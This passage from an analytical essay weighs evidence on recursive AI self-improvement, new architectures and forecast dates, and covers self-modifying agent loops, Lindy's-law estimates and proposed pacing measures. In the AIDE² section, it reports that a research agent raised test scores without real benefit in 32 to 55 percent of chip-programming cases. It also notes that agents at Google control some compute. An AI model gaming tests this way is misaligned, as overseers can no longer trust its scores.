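- If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ to exceed 1, which means that each percentage gain gets easier as the gains accumulate.

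Whitfill and Wu consider φ above 1 fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. In the middle case, where compute and labour count equally, the formula gives the same cut that Eth and Davidson make, from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in the relative price of labour and compute with changes in how much of each the companies used. Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. Another version, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its leading model, gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean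 that adding researchers contributes nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a company gives each researcher 100 times as many calculations. Price has changed tenfold and use a hundredfold, so σ is ln 100/ln 10, or 2. Now suppose that training a leading model also comes to take 100 times as many calculations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and each researcher can run the same number of them. Measured in experiments, price has changed tenfold and use has not changed, so σ is zero.

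Both estimates have weaknesses. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed σ, but it lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The version that accounts for model size relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. They also couldn't separate researchers from other staff, and they had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements.

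The evidence on scaling up architectures is probably a better guide to which version applies here. Small tests often rank good designs wrongly, so architecture research depends more on large experiments than, say, work on chip code.

A more efficient architecture makes every experiment more productive, but it doesn't remove this limit. If the company also uses the architecture to train a better leading model, the number of experiments it can run at that model's size stays the same. Getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would help more. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed. If each generation of AI improved at it, the number of useful experiments would grow even on the same chips. Research taste, which includes this skill, could therefore affect r directly.

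*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better software can speed up research. Greater efficiency lets a company do more AI research on the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so extra work on one task can't fully replace missing work on another. An architecture that only made AI more efficient would therefore help less and less as the remaining human tasks limited overall progress, as Amdahl's law implies. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list both kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and the compute that runs the AI researchers.

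### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some experiments have run a loop for many rounds. The best known change only the harness, which is much quicker to test than a new architecture.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI developed with the University of British Columbia in 2025, replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which produce new versions by rewriting their own code, but the underlying language model stays the same. Sakana AI reports that the system raised its score on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it.

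This loop is recursive in form because the agent that gets better at programming also writes the next changes. But a better programmer isn't always better at improving agents. Chen and colleagues note in their October 2026 audit of self-improvement studies that a coding agent's own score can differ from how well its descendants perform.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also compared it with a version whose improver stayed fixed. According to Chen and colleagues, this kind of comparison tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It can't show that a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the two runs soon have different agents to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's higher score is good evidence of a better coding agent, but not that later rounds went faster. Sakana AI also says it has seen self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in deployment.

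*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that tests the recursive step more directly. In the inner loop, a research agent with a fixed budget tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system keeps the new version only if its solutions score better on data that the research agent never saw.

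The outer loop tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final AIDE² agent switched strategies when it got stuck. It also worked from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its typical prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was not among the subjects of the tasks used to select it. It also cheated less on a separate set of chip-programming tasks, where the share of cases in which it improved its test score without a matching real benefit fell from 55 to 32 percent.

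Later improvements did not come faster. The system accepted its seven improvements at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the second took four steps to find and the last took 22. The agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks.

There was little reason to expect the rounds to speed up, because the human-built agent that ran the outer loop improved the research agent but stayed the same itself. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this part of the experiment was ordinary optimisation.

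Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They put the AI-written agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both started with the same research agent to improve, and each did three runs of 50 steps. Their average final scores were almost the same, 0.780 for the AI-written agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. But the AI-written agent reached its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. If that difference is real, the loop had made its own improver about twice as fast. Three runs each are too few to rule out luck, however, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would cost too much.

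Even a clear success would have limited relevance to architectures. AIDE² tried a new version of its agent about every two hours. A loop that had to train a large network for each version would take far longer per round, and a mistaken choice would waste far more compute.

### What chance alone would produce

The number of accepted changes is a poor measure of progress in a loop like this. Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if none of the proposals were any better than the starting system. Test scores vary by chance, and the loop accepts any proposal that sets a new record. The first proposal has a one in two chance of beating the starting system, the next has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. Over 99 proposals, the expected number accepted is

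$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2.$$

AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. The calculation doesn't fit real loops exactly, since they reuse the same tasks and some proposals don't run. Still, the evidence that AIDE² improved comes from the outside benchmarks, and the number of accepted changes adds almost nothing to it. Chance records also become rarer as a run goes on, so longer gaps between accepted changes don't prove that real progress is slowing.

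The size of the gains can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues describe a system called ECG-RSI whose gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank over three rounds from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. The loop may have been running out of easy improvements, but gains can also shrink because a system is close to the highest possible score, even while its improver gets better. Gains can also grow when the improver stays the same, if it reaches a system that is easier to improve.

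Comparing earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with the same budget can separate these explanations, but only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran such a test. In one, on a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, while the updated improver raised an identical copy's score by 7.2. This is evidence that a loop can improve its own improver at least once. In another, on a system called STOP, the updated improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5, so how well a loop works when it changes only the harness may depend on how capable the model already is.

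One better improver doesn't establish that the gains compound. Chen and colleagues explain that establishing this would take a series of tests in which the improver's advantage grows over time, with a full account of the costs. They did not count how many studies had done this.

Their audit has weaknesses. A language model helped with the first reading of the studies. An independent human reader disagreed with it in 177 cases, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of them. In a random sample that people had also checked, 14 percent of the studies that claimed recursive self-improvement had repeated the full loop and tested the results properly, compared with 22 percent in the audit as a whole. The figure of four out of 26 is more reliable than most of the others because an independent reader checked every comparison behind it.

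### Google's faster releases

The largest companies can run these loops with far more compute than the public studies used. In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains and more frequent releases, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models since October.

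He seems to have meant something much weaker than a closed loop. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the practice as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. On DeepMind's own podcast ten days before the interview appeared, Kavukcuoglu said the lab was still far from a complete cycle in which a system develops successive generations without people. He also told the Financial Times the company did not intend to give up human supervision entirely.

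A more specific claim from the podcast is that agents already control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. If that share is large, Google has begun to remove human control over who gets compute, one of the things Nathan Lambert expected to slow the loop. But as Radar Digital points out, Google hasn't disclosed how much compute the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement came from automating research.

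Frequent releases are also weak evidence that discoveries are coming sooner. All four models belong to the same family, so several of them may use the same advance. A company can also release models more often by finishing each one earlier, with a smaller improvement each time.

METR's estimate that the pace of improvement at Anthropic has doubled is more informative, because it measures ability instead of counting releases. But it covers only one doubling, which a single round of useful tools could have caused. If discoveries were compounding, the pace would keep increasing in later years by more than extra chips and staff could explain.

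## Can anyone predict when the next architecture will arrive?

A self-improvement loop that starts with a new architecture can't close until a person or a model finds that architecture. Expecting this within a few years therefore requires at least a rough date for the discovery, and many researchers say nobody can give one. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that he doesn't know when the next paradigm will arrive, "and nobody else does either". He is probably right about the date, but people can still make a sensible estimate of how likely it is to arrive within a few years, and not knowing the date doesn't mean the wait will be long.

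### What nine years of waiting imply

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander responded, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, to people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs one, but denies that this makes it distant.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will on average go on for about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so his middle estimate for an equally large advance is nine more years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. A companion post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, explains the rule with geysers. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, because arriving in the last hour of such a long wait would be an extraordinary coincidence.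 If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The formula follows from assuming that we are at a random point in the wait. Let s be the number of years since the last advance and u the share of the whole wait that has passed. The whole wait is then s/u, and the next advance comes within t years if u is at least s/(s + t). If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of that is

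$$1-\frac{s}{s+t}=\frac{t}{s+t}.$$

A simpler assumption is that large advances arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance of at least one within $t$ years is then $1-e^{-t/9}$.

| Years from now | Lindy's law | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 28% |
| 5 | 36% | 43% |
| 9 | 50% | 63% |
| 30 | 77% | 96% |

The constant rate and Lindy's law give similar forecasts for the next few years. They differ more over long waits, and in how the forecast changes if nothing happens. If no such advance has come by 2029, the constant rate will still give a 28 percent chance of one in the following three years. Lindy's law will give 20 percent because, under that rule, a longer wait is evidence that these advances are rare.

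Either way, Alexander can fairly reply to his opponents that if they find the timing a complete mystery, they have no grounds for treating a new paradigm as far off. But the same figures also count against confidence in a quick loop, since they put the odds at about three to one against an advance of this size within three years.

The loop itself is less likely than the discovery alone. Alexander points out that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. But they would still have to test a new design at several sizes and train a large model with it. If that took one year, they would have to discover the design within two years to produce a better researcher within three, and the chance would fall to 18 percent.

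A loop also needs a second discovery. At a constant rate of one discovery every nine years, the chance of two or more in five years is about 11 percent. So people who expect a closed loop by 2031 must assume that the first discovery will greatly shorten the wait for the second, or that advances much smaller than the transformer will be enough.

### When to start the clock

Alexander's result depends heavily on which past advance he compares the next one with. His landmarks are neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) and models that reason at length (2024). The table applies Lindy's law to the later landmarks and to one he doesn't list, the first use of attention in translation networks (2014).

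| Last comparable advance | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16% | 24% |
| Attention (2014) | 20% | 29% |
| Transformer (2017) | 25% | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 43% | 56% |
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 60% | 71% |

Someone who thinks the missing step is as large as the invention of neural networks would get about a 4 percent chance of it arriving within three years. The disagreement is therefore about how large a step AI needs, and, as Alexander says, Lindy's law can't settle that. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so for him the missing step is at most about as big as deep learning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also expects AGI to stay within deep learning but without language models, while Gary Marcus expects deep learning to be only one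 ingredient.

Large advances are also hard to date, as the row for attention shows. Networks were using attention at least three years before the transformer appeared in 2017. The transformer's successor could already have been published without anyone recognizing it. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate, and few people saw what it would become.

His list has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, partly because it leaves out advances such as the LSTM in 1997. If the gap is real, it favours Lindy's law over the constant rate. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 landmark, the chance that the next advance would take until 2010 or longer was 21 percent under Lindy's law, and about 2 percent under a constant rate of one advance every nine years.

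### Harder ideas and more researchers

Discoveries take work as well as time, and AI has far more researchers than in 2017. To the objection that people find the easiest ideas first, Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as ideas get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast and AI systems are starting to help, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts and calls the rule "a useful upper bound".

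How far this goes depends on how much harder the ideas get. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort doubles every three years, so the next nine years will contain eight times as much effort as the last nine. If we apply Lindy's law to effort instead of years, the middle estimate for the next advance is only 2.7 years away, when total effort since 2017 will have doubled. But if the next advance needs eight times as much effort as has been made since 2017, the middle estimate goes back to nine years, and if it needs more, the wait is longer still. The estimates of r from past research don't tell us how much effort it will need, because they measure the steady growth of efficiency and not the difficulty of rare large steps.

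More researchers also help only if some of them are looking for new paradigms. Alexander doubts that the leading companies will risk pursuing these while larger language models keep getting better. His doubt is reasonable, but it conflicts with his calculation. If nobody with much compute looks for an alternative until scaling stops working, the chance of finding one should be lower than 25 percent for now and jump later.

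He isn't worried by that because he thinks the search would be short. After a few months of confusion, companies would try the proposals they "already have lying around", and progress would resume. This assumes that one of those proposals works, which Byrnes would dispute. Alexander's companion post also gives an example of a technology that stalled. The airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for anything better. AI progress is unlikely to stop for lack of money, but it could stop if nobody finds the next idea.

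Companies may have held back on continual learning for commercial reasons. One reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that a company that trains a new model every couple of months gains little from a model that keeps learning after release. Each business customer would need its own copy and would have to start again with every upgrade. Another reader replied that the lack of continual learning was the main obstacle to the largest scientific and economic gains, which would be a strong reason to work on it now.

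Automated search gives companies less need to choose between scaling and looking for new architectures, because agents can test thousands of small designs while researchers carry on scaling. Meta and others already do this. It raises the chance of finding a design close to existing ones, but helps much less with finding one that looks bad in every small test.

### Forecasts and targets

Several people and organisations have put dates on related events. Byrnes says nobody knows when the next paradigm will arrive, but he tends to guess "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025. He won't rule out 2030, noting that large language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. His impression of current research makes him doubt an earlier date. Under Lindy's law, the probability of arrival within his range is less than 40 percent, with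 the rest divided between earlier and later dates. RussellThor gives even odds that transformers will find a better architecture by 2030. That is more optimistic than the one-in-three chance under Lindy's law, though a design can be better without being as big an advance as the transformer.

The other forecasts concern the automation of research, which could happen with or without a new architecture. Clark thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that a model will train its own successor by the end of 2028, but he doesn't expect it in 2026. He thinks a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two, and that leading models may take longer because they are expensive and so many people work on them.

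OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said in October 2025 that the company's goal was to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that the company has met an intermediate goal, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

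An intern is still far from a researcher. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday by a person. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI says the researcher it wants by 2028 would work under human supervision, so the company could reach its target without closing the loop. It also says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

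A panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did come by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the 80 percent by the 25 percent gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

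At the other extreme is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the project's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human ones and no AI. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

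Forecasters' dates move a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how others also revised their views after the METR report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain unmoved. It is good that people respond to evidence, but a forecast is not very firm if one uncertain estimate about one company can move it by a year or more.

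The 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because they refer to different events. AI could take over AI research years before it outperformed professionals in every office job, particularly if Reed is right about the shortage of data for other work. The panel also answered six months before METR's report.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

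Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. However, he and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

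The worst forecasting miss is also the one most relevant to a new architecture. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium problems, which each have a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Many doubters expect the same gap to keep models from finding a new architecture.

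This is a reason to take short waits more seriously, but the record is mixed. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. For example, forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So people can predict scores on known benchmarks fairly well a year ahead.

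Predictions for several years ahead have done worse. Late in 2025, experts expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out, though, that the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

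The most aggressive forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to about 75 percent. Their scenario was still more accurate than most of the cautious forecasts.

Nearly all of these predictions concern how fast existing methods improve, which forecasters can estimate by extrapolating from past results. They have no similar series of results for predicting when an architecture as important as the transformer will next appear. The mathematics results show that experts can badly underestimate how soon AI will solve a problem people have already posed, but finding a new paradigm may not be that kind of problem.

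### Preparing without a date

Some companies have begun to slow parts of their work without waiting for agreement on dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his statement that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. A commenter asked whether Anthropic might be using the time for later stages of training on models it had just pretrained, and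 outsiders can't tell whether it is.

Postponing Anthropic's run will probably gain very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, including experiments that could improve the postponed run.

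Research can easily shift to other models when a company restricts work on one. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the number of chips allocated to that class of model for one kind of training fell by 59 percent in a week, according to the company's figures from August. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase in chips for those models offset about 85 percent of the fall.

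Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The white-collar delay is longer because the waits add up over successive generations of models.

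A waiting period also suits an unpredictable discovery better than a single delay does, because it starts when a new model exists and nobody has to forecast when that will be. It would also set a minimum time between generations. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each major improvement would allow only about four to six generations a year, however fast the research became.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether that would be enough. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he thinks it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one.

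None of these measures would do much about the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which would need only a few chips. He thinks people should work out how to make such a system safe, and how to test it in isolation, while it still looks irrelevant. If it resembles the brain, people can start now by studying brains. Whether it arrives in five years or 25 makes little difference to him, since people already plan 25 years ahead for retirement and climate change.
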